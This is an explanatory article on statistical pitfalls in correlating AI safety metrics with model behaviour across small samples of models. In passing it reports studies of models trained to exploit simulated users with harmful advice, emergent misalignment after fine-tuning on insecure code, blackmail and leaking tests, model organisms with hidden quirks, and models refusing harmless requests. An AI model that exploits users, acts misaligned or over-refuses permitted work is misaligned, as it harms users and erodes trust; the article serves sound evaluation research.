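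*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable language models made worse forecasts of certain quantities that grow fast and then collapse. Among ten OpenAI models, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.80, with a p-value of 0.005 from the usual approximation and 0.008 from random shuffling. Among five Anthropic models, the correlation was −0.82, but the same two methods gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.13. The choice of test mattered more for the smaller group, and the evidence there was weaker even though the correlation was about the same.

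Ten units have over 3.6 million possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. For larger samples, several thousand random shuffles are enough. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, advises adding one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total number of shuffles, so that the p-value is never zero. In simulations by Humphreys and colleagues, a permutation test at the 0.05 level gave a false positive in 4.5% to 5.9% of samples.

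A permutation test does not produce an interval, so it does not show how strong the relationship might be. It also assumes that, if the metric were useless, any outcome could equally well have belonged to any model, which is false when some of the models are closely related.

### Why the bootstrap misleads in very small samples

Many papers compute their intervals with a bootstrap. To bootstrap six models, researchers draw six at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are missing. They compute r for that draw, repeat both steps thousands of times, and usually report the range of the middle 95% of results, called a percentile interval.

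Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples, because a small sample tends to understate its population's spread and the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating that spread. For the average of six normally distributed values, a 95% percentile interval would contain the true average only about 87% of the time.

Bootstrapping a correlation from only six models causes further problems. A bootstrap sample contains four different models on average, and about one in 50 contains just two, which forces r to be +1 or −1. Model F is missing from a third of the samples. Correlations are high in the samples that include F and widely scattered in the rest, so the lower end of the interval depends almost entirely on the samples without F.

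More elaborate bootstraps correct some of this. Humphreys and colleagues tested one of them, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. With ten units and a true correlation of 0.9, its intervals contained that value 92% of the time, compared with 95% for Fisher's. The difference is not large, but they did not test samples smaller than ten.

The bootstrap is still useful because a large gap between its interval and Fisher's suggests that a few points are producing the correlation. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a sample of 17 points with outliers and an r of 0.49. Fisher's interval is 0.01 to 0.79, but the bootstrap interval is −0.19 to 0.87. In a second sample, without outliers, the two intervals nearly coincide.

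### More prompts per model

A result based on thousands of responses may have far fewer independent data points. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, 28 models each answered about 330 questions at the longest forecasting horizon, for a total of about 9,240 forecasts. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42. If each forecast were an independent data point, the 95% interval would be −0.44 to −0.40. Merrill and colleagues correctly use a sample size of 28 and report an interval of −0.72 to −0.02.

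More prompts help when a model's score is noisy, but they make almost no difference once the scores are steady. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models, one of which used 1,320 outputs per model. Eight of the nine tests were reliable, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99, but the average rank correlation between those eight was only 0.25. With 15 models, the standard error of a single rank correlation near zero is about 0.27, however many outputs each model produces.

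Dementaviciute and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in that average by leaving out one model at a time, which gave an interval of 0.00 to 0.50. For the five models they accessed through developers' interfaces, the average was 0.00, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.19 from resampling the test items. This second interval describes how much the tests' agreement about the same five models could vary if the items changed. It is much too narrow to apply to other models, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

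### More pairs

Kendall's τ and pairwise accuracy use every pair of units, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of units. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), 30 for each of three language models, by how interpretable their features are and how well they can steer a model's behaviour. Pooling all 90 would give 4,005 pairs, while comparing SAEs only within each language model gives 435 pairs per model.

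These pairs are not independent. If SAE A beats B on both measures, and B beats C on both, then A must also beat C on both, so the third pair adds nothing. If the two measures are unrelated, the variance of τ over n independent units is

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For 30 SAEs, the standard error is 0.13. If the 435 pairs were independent, it would be 0.05. The 435 pairs therefore give about as much precision as 60 independent pairs, and the 4,005 pairs from 90 SAEs give about as much as 195, or roughly two independent pairs per SAE.

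Even 90 may be too high a count of independent data points. The SAEs cover combinations of designs and sparsity levels, and SAEs with the same design probably score similarly for that reason alone. The study has three data points on whether interpretability predicts steering in a new language model.

### More versions from one developer

Models from the same developer often share training data, methods and safety policies. Suppose that a sample has equal numbers of models from each developer, m per developer, and that the metric and the outcome are in fact unrelated. The correlation then varies between samples about as much as it would with this many unrelated models:

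n / (1 + (m − 1)·a·b)

Here a is the correlation between the metric scores of two models from the same developer, and b is the same correlation for the outcome. With 20 models, five from each of four developers, and a and b both 0.7, the sample is worth about seven unrelated models. If developers differ in only one of the two variables, a or b is zero and the sample is still worth 20 unrelated models. Both correlations are therefore worth checking before dismissing a study for including several versions of one model.

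Some versions hardly count as separate models. In the 28-model sample of Merrill and colleagues, two Mistral Large entries were the same model under different names, and two Grok 4 Fast entries differed only in whether reasoning was switched on. Merrill and colleagues grouped the 28 models into 16 release families and drew one model from each family at random, 10,000 times. The correlation was negative in every draw, with a median of −0.61, so the near-duplicates had somewhat weakened the result rather than created it.

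### Leave out each model, then each developer

A leave-one-out check recomputes the correlation with each unit removed in turn. For the six-model table, removing any one of models A to E gives an r between 0.89 and 0.96, but removing F gives 0.50. Reporting this check would show readers that the high correlation depends on model F.

The next step is to remove each developer's models in turn and recompute the correlation. When Merrill and colleagues did this for seven companies, their correlation of −0.42 ranged from −0.35 to −0.53. They also tested the models on historical measles epidemics, where removing Mistral's three models shrank the correlation from −0.40 to −0.20. The correlation stayed negative every time, which is good evidence that no single company produced its direction, but the strength of the measles result is much less certain.

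The range from a leave-one-out check is not a confidence interval. Removing one model out of 50 will barely change the correlation, even when the correlation is quite uncertain. The check can also miss the influence of two unusual models, because removing either one leaves the other in the sample.

Resampling by developer gives an approximate interval. Researchers draw developers with replacement and include every model from each one they draw. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used this method on the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test described in the first section. That correlation is adjusted for general knowledge and covers 19 models from eight developers. Treating the models as independent gives an interval of about 0.33 to 0.90, while resampling the developers gives 0.17 to 0.97.

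Two other models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46, with a developer interval from −0.22 to 0.90. With only eight developers, this interval has the usual weaknesses of a small bootstrap. Wang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, not as a test.

### Two correlations that did not last

The apparent trade-off mentioned in the first section, from the same audit, was between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. As the researchers added models, the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records of agents' behaviour that a model recognises as harmless, and AgentHarm safety is higher when a model completes less of the harmful tasks it receives.

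The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.64 runs from −0.95 to +0.31, and reporting it would have been enough warning. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven.

The published scores for the 18 models show how much the choice of seven can matter. Here are two sets with no model in common:

| Set with ρ = −0.96 | R-Judge specificity | AgentHarm safety | Set with ρ = +0.96 | R-Judge specificity | AgentHarm safety |
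|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.89 | o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.81 | Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.78 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.60 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 0.51 | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.42 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.35 | Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.24 |

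A laboratory that tested only the models on the left would conclude that models better at recognising harmless behaviour are also more likely to carry out harmful tasks, while one that tested only those on the right would conclude the opposite. These sets were hand-picked to show what is possible, and a random set would rarely be so extreme. There are 31,824 ways to choose seven models from 18, and if the two scores were unrelated, we would expect about 90 of those sets to have a correlation of at least 0.96 in either direction. More moderate correlations often arise by chance. A quarter of random sets of seven reached 0.5 in either direction, which is about what unrelated scores would produce.

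The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain. Its interval runs from −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off remains possible, as does the opposite. The correlation is −0.22 without OpenAI's six models and +0.39 without Meta's three. The audit shows that there was no good evidence of a trade-off, but not that the two scores are unrelated.

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. Reporting an interval would not have been enough of a warning here, because the Fisher interval for 0.85 runs from 0.31 to 0.98, which excludes 0.16. That interval covers only random sampling error. The first nine models a team happens to test are not a random sample, and they may resemble each other or differ from later additions in ways the interval does not account for.

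Some of the audit's other correlations were steadier. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for recognising unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, and the correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer the researchers removed.

A claim that a correlation has changed also needs an interval for the difference, not just the two correlations side by side. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaking shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample from 21 models to 40. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so the data do not show that the relationship itself changed.

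Power was also low. With 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 would produce a significant result only about 35% of the time, and the true correlation would have to be 0.62 to produce one 80% of the time. A nonsignificant correlation in a sample this small is therefore very weak evidence that a metric is useless.

### The best of many metrics

All the intervals so far assume that researchers tested one metric and would have reported it whatever the result. More often, they try several metrics, or one metric at many layers of a network, and report the strongest correlation, which is then partly due to luck.

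*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) calculates how much the top-scoring candidate's score overstates its true value. If ten equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the best score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. If the errors are independent but not normal, the average is at most 2.1 standard deviations. With eight models, the r of a metric unrelated to the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.38, so the best of ten independent metrics of this kind will have an r of about 0.57 on average.

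In 2009, psychologists and neuroscientists argued about why brain-imaging studies were reporting very high correlations between brain activity and personality. Vul and colleagues blamed researchers for selecting the brain regions with the strongest correlations and then measuring the correlation in those same regions. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought the main cause was small samples combined with strict significance thresholds.

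Yarkoni imagined a study of 20 people and ten brain regions chosen in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4 with some trait. To allow for ten tests, the researchers require a p-value below 0.005. A region needs an r of at least 0.60 to pass, and each has only a 13% chance of doing so. In his simulations, the regions that passed had an average r of 0.69. With a stricter threshold of 0.001 and a true correlation of 0.3, the average r among results that passed was 0.73.

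The strict threshold limits false positives, but it guarantees that any correlation that passes is too large. It also hides the fact that all ten regions in the example are equally related to the trait. On average only one or two reach significance, and the researchers might well conclude that those regions are special. Researchers who test ten safety metrics on a few models and report that one works can make the same mistake.

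Yarkoni also cites a study of 14 people that found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in one brain region. When members of the same research group repeated the study with 53 people, the correlation was −0.28.

A permutation test can allow for the search, provided that the authors disclose everything they tried:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the models, keeping each model's scores on all the metrics together.
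2. Compute every metric's correlation with the shuffled outcomes, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report how often the largest correlation was at least as large as the one in the real data.

This procedure accounts for overlap between the metrics, so it does not penalise ten near-copies of one metric as if they were ten separate attempts. Dementaviciute and colleagues used a version of it when they investigated why their persuasion tests disagreed. They grouped the tests in 18 ways, for example by topic or by whether the task involved manipulation. Three groupings that described the task had p-values between 0.021 and 0.037 before correction. After correction for all 18, the p-values were between 0.23 and 0.39, and the researchers treat the pattern as only indicative.

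Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models to please simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. They then checked whether seven safety benchmarks had predicted which models would exploit those users. Seven benchmarks, three training environments and two outcome measures give 42 correlations. Six were significant, compared with about two that we would expect by chance. Scores on a discrimination benchmark correlated with harmful exploitation at −0.64 in one environment and +0.65 in another, but neither correlation would remain significant after correcting for 42 tests.

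The benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, predicted behavior much better in an environment where users asked for advice about harmful habits. Models that had scored as less sycophantic exploited users less, with a correlation of −0.87. If the 11 models were independent, the p-value would be about 0.0005, and multiplying it by 42 would still give only 0.02. This calculation is possible because Eshuijs and colleagues published the full table of correlations. The main reservation is that five of the 11 models were different sizes of the same Qwen model, so they may not be independent.

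### When the faults combine

Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate metrics, each with a true correlation of 0.30 with misaligned behaviour, and their errors are unrelated. It can test only eight models. It might choose them at random, or take four from the best-behaved tenth and four from the worst-behaved tenth. By the formula for extreme groups, sampling from the extremes raises the expected correlation from 0.30 to 0.49.

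If the true correlation is 0.30, the laboratory has about a 4% chance of seeing an r of at least 0.8 with eight models. On Fisher's scale, 0.8 becomes 1.10 and 0.30 becomes 0.31, and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The gap is 1.76 standard errors, and the 4% is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much. If p is the chance for one metric, the chance that at least one of ten metrics reaches 0.8 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

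| Chance of an r of at least 0.8 with eight models | One metric | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| True r = 0, either way of choosing models | about 1% | about 8% |
| True r = 0.30, models chosen at random | about 4% | about 33% |
| True r = 0.30, outer tenths of behaviour | about 11% | about 67% |

These figures are approximate, partly because Fisher's method treats the data as normally distributed, while models from two extreme groups form two clusters. Allowing for the clusters raises the last row slightly, to about 13% and 75%. The chances for the best of ten are lower if the metrics resemble each other.

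So a laboratory whose metrics each account for 9% of the variation in behaviour has about a two-in-three chance of finding one that appears to account for at least 64%. This can happen without any fabrication or miscalculation. Each choice has an ordinary justification, since testing only extreme cases saves money, the laboratory can afford only eight models, and trying ten metrics is sensible when nobody knows which will work.

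Reporting an ordinary confidence interval does not solve the problem. For a single metric and a random sample, the 95% interval lies entirely above the true correlation 2.5% of the time, as it should. This rises to about 22% when the metric is the best of ten, and to about 54% when the sample is also limited to the top and bottom tenths. A leave-one-out check may not help either, because the inflated correlation need not depend on any one model.

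If the authors disclose that they tried ten metrics, a reader can make a rough correction by using a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one, replacing 1.96 with 2.81. For an r of 0.80 with eight models, the interval then widens from [0.22, 0.96] to [−0.16, 0.98]. This adjusts for trying ten metrics but not for the extreme groups, so the correction for those is still needed. If the authors don't disclose how many metrics they tried, the most informative evidence is the winning metric's correlation on new models.

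## Test whether general capability, release date or another shared cause explains the result

A correlation between a metric and an outcome can replicate consistently on new models and still come from a confounder, a cause that affects both. In machine learning, the usual confounder is general progress. Newer and larger models score higher on almost everything, so two otherwise unrelated measures will rise together in a sample that mixes old and new models.

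Suppose a laboratory computes an honesty metric for four models from an old generation and four from a new one, then counts how many of 12 harmful requests each model refuses:

| Old generation | Metric | Requests refused | New generation | Metric | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | T | 7 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | U | 8 | 7 |
| R | 3 | 1 | V | 9 | 10 |
| S | 4 | 3 | W | 10 | 8 |

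Across all eight models, r is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.98 by Fisher's method. Within each generation, r, ρ and τ are all exactly zero. The metric distinguishes the two generations, which the laboratory could already tell apart, but doesn't help it choose between T, U, V and W.

A leave-one-out check does not reveal the problem, because r stays between 0.85 and 0.90 whichever model the laboratory removes. Testing more models from the same two generations would only narrow the interval around 0.88. The range formula from the second section also wrongly predicts an r of 0.54 within a generation, because it assumes that the slope between generations holds inside them.

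### Compare like with like

The most direct check is to compute the correlation separately within each generation, developer or model family. In the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlations between capability and safety within developers varied in sign and averaged near zero. A single group is often too small to be informative, so researchers can combine groups by subtracting each group's average from both the metric and the outcome, then correlating what is left. In the table, subtracting 2.5 from every old score and 8.5 from every new one reduces r to zero.

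A permutation test should likewise shuffle outcomes only among models of the same generation. For the eight models there are 576 such shuffles, and 56% of them give a pooled r of at least 0.88.

Subtracting group averages only corrects for the groups that researchers thought of. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 19 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave oddly so that researchers can test auditing tools on them. These organisms gave false baking advice or kept mentioning Italian food or submarines. Some quirks are easier to spot than others, so the researchers subtracted the quirk's average from each organism's scores. They then compared the organisms' general abilities with how clearly a logit lens, a tool that translates internal activations into words, revealed the quirk. The rank correlation was 0.76 for general knowledge,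 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for how closely the organism's written reasoning resembled the original model's.

The training method explained most of this. Nine organisms learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ten learned by imitating examples. After subtracting each quirk's average, a random organism from the first group scored higher than a random one from the second 90% of the time on general knowledge and 96% of the time on the logit lens. Better-preserved abilities may make a quirk easier to read, or training on preferences may separately preserve abilities and make quirks easier to read. With 19 organisms that differ in so many ways at once, we can't tell which explanation is right.

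### Partial correlation

When the suspected cause is a number, such as a release date or a capability score, the equivalent check is a partial correlation. To compute it:

1. Fit a line that predicts the metric from the release date, and record how far each model lies above or below it.
2. Do the same for the outcome.
3. Correlate the two sets of differences.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses this method on language models fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on several others. Models that do well on the kind of data they trained on usually do well on other data too, so scores on any two of the other test sets would correlate for that reason alone. The paper therefore tests whether a model that does better than expected on one of these test sets also does better than expected on another.

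A reader without the raw data can get the same answer from three published correlations. Writing m for the metric, o for the outcome and d for the date,

partial r = (r_mo − r_md · r_od) / √((1 − r_md²)(1 − r_od²))

If release date alone linked the metric to the outcome, their correlation would be r_md · r_od, the product of their correlations with date. If both of those correlations are 0.7, the product is 0.49, and controlling for date reduces a reported r of 0.60 to a partial r of 0.22.

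Each variable that researchers adjust for reduces the effective sample size by one, so with one adjustment the standard error on Fisher's scale rises to 1/√(n − 4). For the eight models in the table, the partial correlation of zero has an interval from −0.75 to 0.75. The laboratory's correlation of 0.88 is therefore not evidence of a link within generations, but the data do not rule one out.

Adjustment also works only as well as the shared cause is measured. Suppose that true capability correlates at 0.8 with both the metric and the outcome and is the only thing connecting them, so that the two correlate at 0.64. If researchers adjust for a benchmark score whose reliability as a measure of capability is 0.7, a partial correlation of 0.35 remains, which they could easily mistake for a real link between the metric and the outcome.

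### How strongly AI scores rise together

The research organisation Epoch AI computed rank correlations between 15 AI benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a correlation of about 0.7 between a new metric and an established benchmark may be no higher than the correlation between two benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component behind such scores and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise.

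Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will tend to correlate more strongly with each other, since "models separated by years differ on almost any task". METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench only covers models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about neighbouring models, which fits this explanation.

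The best-known early study of this problem in AI safety is Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, using the weighted sum that varied most across models, and computed its rank correlation with various safety benchmarks. For two tests that they classed as measures of alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the correlations across chat models were 0.79 and 0.62. Training compute correlated with the two tests about as strongly, at 0.80 and 0.62. They cautioned that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good. The models they tested are now several generations old.

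In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 more varied models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks because scores had bunched together or answer formats had distorted the rankings. Among the rest, benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Results were more mixed for safety benchmarks. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

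For example, accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

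Desai and colleagues found that the scoring method was another shared cause besides capability. Benchmarks that use an AI judge resembled each other more than benchmarks of the same concept did. Racial-bias and gender-bias tests from the same benchmark also agreed more than two gender-bias tests from different benchmarks did.

These patterns held both among models released before October 2024 and among those released later, so they do not depend on combining the two groups. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the general component of ability, and they suggest that future studies do so. One pair of concepts clearly does not just rise with progress, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

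### How much of this is release date?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a July 2026 leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The main tests used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why benchmark scores vary together. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%.

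Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and therefore reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure. The width of the interval, from −5.3 to 32.7, matters much more than the 0.1-point shortfall. With one row per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold. The main factor clearly follows release date, but we can't tell from this leaderboard how much of the agreement between benchmarks is due to release date.

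A factor that accounts for 59.6% of the shared variation is still dominant, so models released at the same time also differ in general ability. Adjusting for date alone would not rule out general ability as an explanation for a metric's success. Zhu also cites Kearns's analysis of an older leaderboard, in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

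### Compare the metric with a trivial predictor

Release date is easy to look up, so a metric that predicts no better than release date is not worth computing. In the eight-model table, model generation has a correlation of 0.94 with refusals, compared with 0.88 for the metric.

Zhu's study includes a comparison of this kind. It predicts scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work for models left out of the fitting:

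| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from those benchmarks | 81% |

A new metric that explained half of the variation in these scores would have a correlation of 0.7 with them, yet it would add almost nothing to the trivial predictors. The useful figure is how much a metric improves predictions when a model combines it with those predictors. Here the three factors reduce the error somewhat more than a simple average does, though Zhu found that the simple average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees.

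Comparisons with other measures of progress are also easy to pass. To study AI prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a capability scale from thousands of benchmark scores. The scale had rank correlations of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with Epoch AI's own capability index. Its correlation with a leaderboard of human preferences was −0.70, negative as expected because the best model there has rank one. Zhu writes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". A harder test compared the scale with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10, which Zhu counts as a failure.

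### Look for outcomes that the metric should not predict

If a metric predicts an outcome it could not affect or detect, a shared cause probably explains the correlation. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control.

Wang, Bau and Wallace studied a second set of model organisms, made up of 80 small models that had each learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, based on features such as price and brand. An AI investigator tried to work out each rule using various interpretability tools. Models with better general knowledge and chat quality seemed easier to investigate, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for every version of the investigator.

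One version had no tool and never interacted with the model. It received only ten example decisions, all consistent with the rule. The model's general knowledge could not have helped this version, yet the correlation was just as strong.

The complexity of the rules explained the result. Some rules depended on only one feature, such as whether the car was used. These were easier to guess from ten examples, and training a model to follow them did less damage to its other abilities. The researchers had already adjusted for the number of steps in each rule, but a rule with three steps can still depend on only one feature. They then measured how closely the best single-feature rule matched each hidden rule. After they adjusted for this, the correlations with capability fell to around zero.

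The researchers avoided this problem by retraining all 80 models on the same rules with a different method, then testing whether the *change* in a model's scores predicted the change in the investigator's success. A rule's complexity is the same before and after, so it cancels out. With the logit lens, changes in the model's scores explained 25% of the variation in the change in the investigator's success, beyond what the number of steps in the rule explained. Without a tool, the figure was 1%, as it should be. This is much better evidence for the logit lens than the original correlations, even though retraining may have altered other things that matter.

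Fine-tuning can also create a shared cause by damaging a model. A damaged model may give false answers because it has lost factual knowledge, and a test of deception could count those answers as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of emergent misalignment, flags any fine-tuned model whose capability score drops by more than five percentage points. It also pairs each model with a control that has the same training settings and random seed but different answers in its training data. If the control loses as much ability without becoming misaligned, lost ability is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

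### Does the forecast concern the prompts or the data?

The shared cause may lie in the test items instead of the models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from its very first step. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and there were two main training sets. One contained insecure code. The other presented the same code as educational material, a framing that had largely prevented emergent misalignment in earlier research. The forecast worked as follows:

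1. For each test prompt, Nadaf chose a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The "margin" is the log-probability the model assigns to the misaligned answer minus the log-probability it assigns to the aligned one, so it rises as the model shifts towards misalignment.
2. Before any training, Nadaf calculated the first update that a training set would make to the model, and how quickly a small step in that direction would raise or lower each prompt's margin. This is the first-step reading.
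3. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each training set with three random seeds and measured the margins again at six points, up to step 375.
4. After averaging related prompts into 75 clusters, Nadaf correlated the readings with the actual changes in margin.

The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every point for both training sets, and was already that high by step 20. A calculation made before training therefore predicted a good deal about what training would do.

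This result does not establish that the reading could screen training data for danger, because the reading for one training set predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well as those caused by its own. Across the 75 clusters, the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.99. Some prompts have margins that move easily under any fine-tuning, and this affects both the reading and the eventual change. Answer length may be part of the reason, because the margin adds up log-probabilities over every token. Nadaf interprets the correlation as showing which prompts move and does not claim that it shows which data move them. The sample size for that second question is the number of training sets, and the forecast covered only two.

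Comparing average readings between training sets would have been misleading. Adjusted for the size of the update, the average was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.024 for ordinary helpful chat, and 0.032 for insecure code with the answers shuffled among the prompts. A laboratory that screened data by this number would have rejected the harmless chat before the unshuffled insecure code.

Nadaf subtracts the educational reading from the insecure reading on each prompt, so that whatever makes a prompt easy to move cancels out. The insecure reading was higher in 69% of clusters. The average difference was only about 7% of the level the two readings shared, though its interval excluded zero. This is evidence that the framing of the code affects the first step, but it does not establish that the difference predicts behaviour. When the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure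 code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code, which is the reverse of the expected order.

A direct test would correlate the difference in readings with the difference in how far each prompt's margin moved. To support using the readings for screening, researchers would need to collect them for dozens of training sets and check whether the sets with higher readings produced more misaligned models.

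### When adjusting removes real signal

Adjusting for release date can make a good metric look weak. Suppose developers have made models more honest every year and the honesty metric measures this well. Most of the variation in honesty is then between years, and adjusting for release date removes it. Only a narrow range of honesty remains, along with noise, so even a good metric may have a low partial correlation. The eight-model table is consistent with this explanation. The new models may really be more honest, and the differences within each generation may be too small for the metric to detect.

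Zhu makes the same point about the leaderboard, where the part of the scores that follows release date includes real improvements in data and training methods. No statistical adjustment can separate those improvements from other changes that happened at the same time. Zhu advises buyers choosing between current models to compare models released at about the same time.

Whether to adjust depends on how the laboratory will use the metric. If it is choosing among this year's release candidates, the within-generation figure is the relevant one. If it is deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model, the unadjusted correlation is more useful, although release date might predict the outcome just as well. If it plans to train models to score higher on the metric, neither figure is enough, because raising the metric may not change whatever made it rise with the outcome. The laboratory would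 need an experiment that changes the metric and measures the outcome, like the one in which strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned.

Adjustment can also create a correlation where none exists. Suppose researchers control for a capability index that averages four unrelated benchmarks, two of which are the metric and the outcome. Among models with the same index, a higher score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on the others, so the partial correlation between metric and outcome is −0.33 instead of zero. Epoch AI's capability index, for example, has a median correlation of 0.90 with benchmarks that are also its inputs. Researchers who adjust for general capability should therefore exclude both the metric and the outcome from the index.

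## Judge a weak correlation: narrow range, noise and the risks of correcting for them

A laboratory that compares only models of the same generation, or only models that passed its earlier tests, may find a weak correlation even if its metric is good. Suppose an honesty metric has a correlation of 0.80 with honest behaviour across all the models a laboratory trains, and both are normally distributed. If the laboratory keeps only the top fifth of models on the metric and then measures their behaviour, the expected correlation among them is only 0.53.

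The formula is the one for extreme groups, except that u, the ratio of the metric's spread in the sample to its spread in the population of use, is now below 1. If researchers keep only the top share p of a normal distribution,

u² = 1 + cm − m²

where c is the cut-off and m = φ(c)/p is the average score of the units they keep. For the top fifth, c is 0.842 and m is 1.400, so u is 0.47.

| Units kept | u | True r = 0.30 | True r = 0.50 | True r = 0.80 |
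|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The metric's forecasts are no less accurate than before, but there is less variation left to predict. A laboratory choosing among the top fifth should therefore use the 0.53. It should not conclude from that figure that the metric was poor at finding the top fifth.

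That mistake is easy to make with a small sample. If the laboratory tests eight models from the top fifth, it has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant correlation, and will probably report that the metric doesn't work.

### Undo the narrowing

If the researchers selected units on the metric itself, the correction for extreme groups works here too, and now raises r instead of lowering it:

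r = r' / √(u² + r'²(1 − u²))

Psychologists call this formula Thorndike's Case 2, after the Thorndike who reported the pilot study. For the example, it gives 0.53 / √(0.22 + 0.28 × 0.78), which is again 0.80.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, has an example with real data. Among people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, the correlation between their total scores was 0.66. Among those with more than 1,200 on the SAT, it was 0.43, and u was 0.51. The correction gives 0.68, which is close. (The chapter prints the formula with 1/u where it should have 1/u², and anyone who used that version would get 0.77.)

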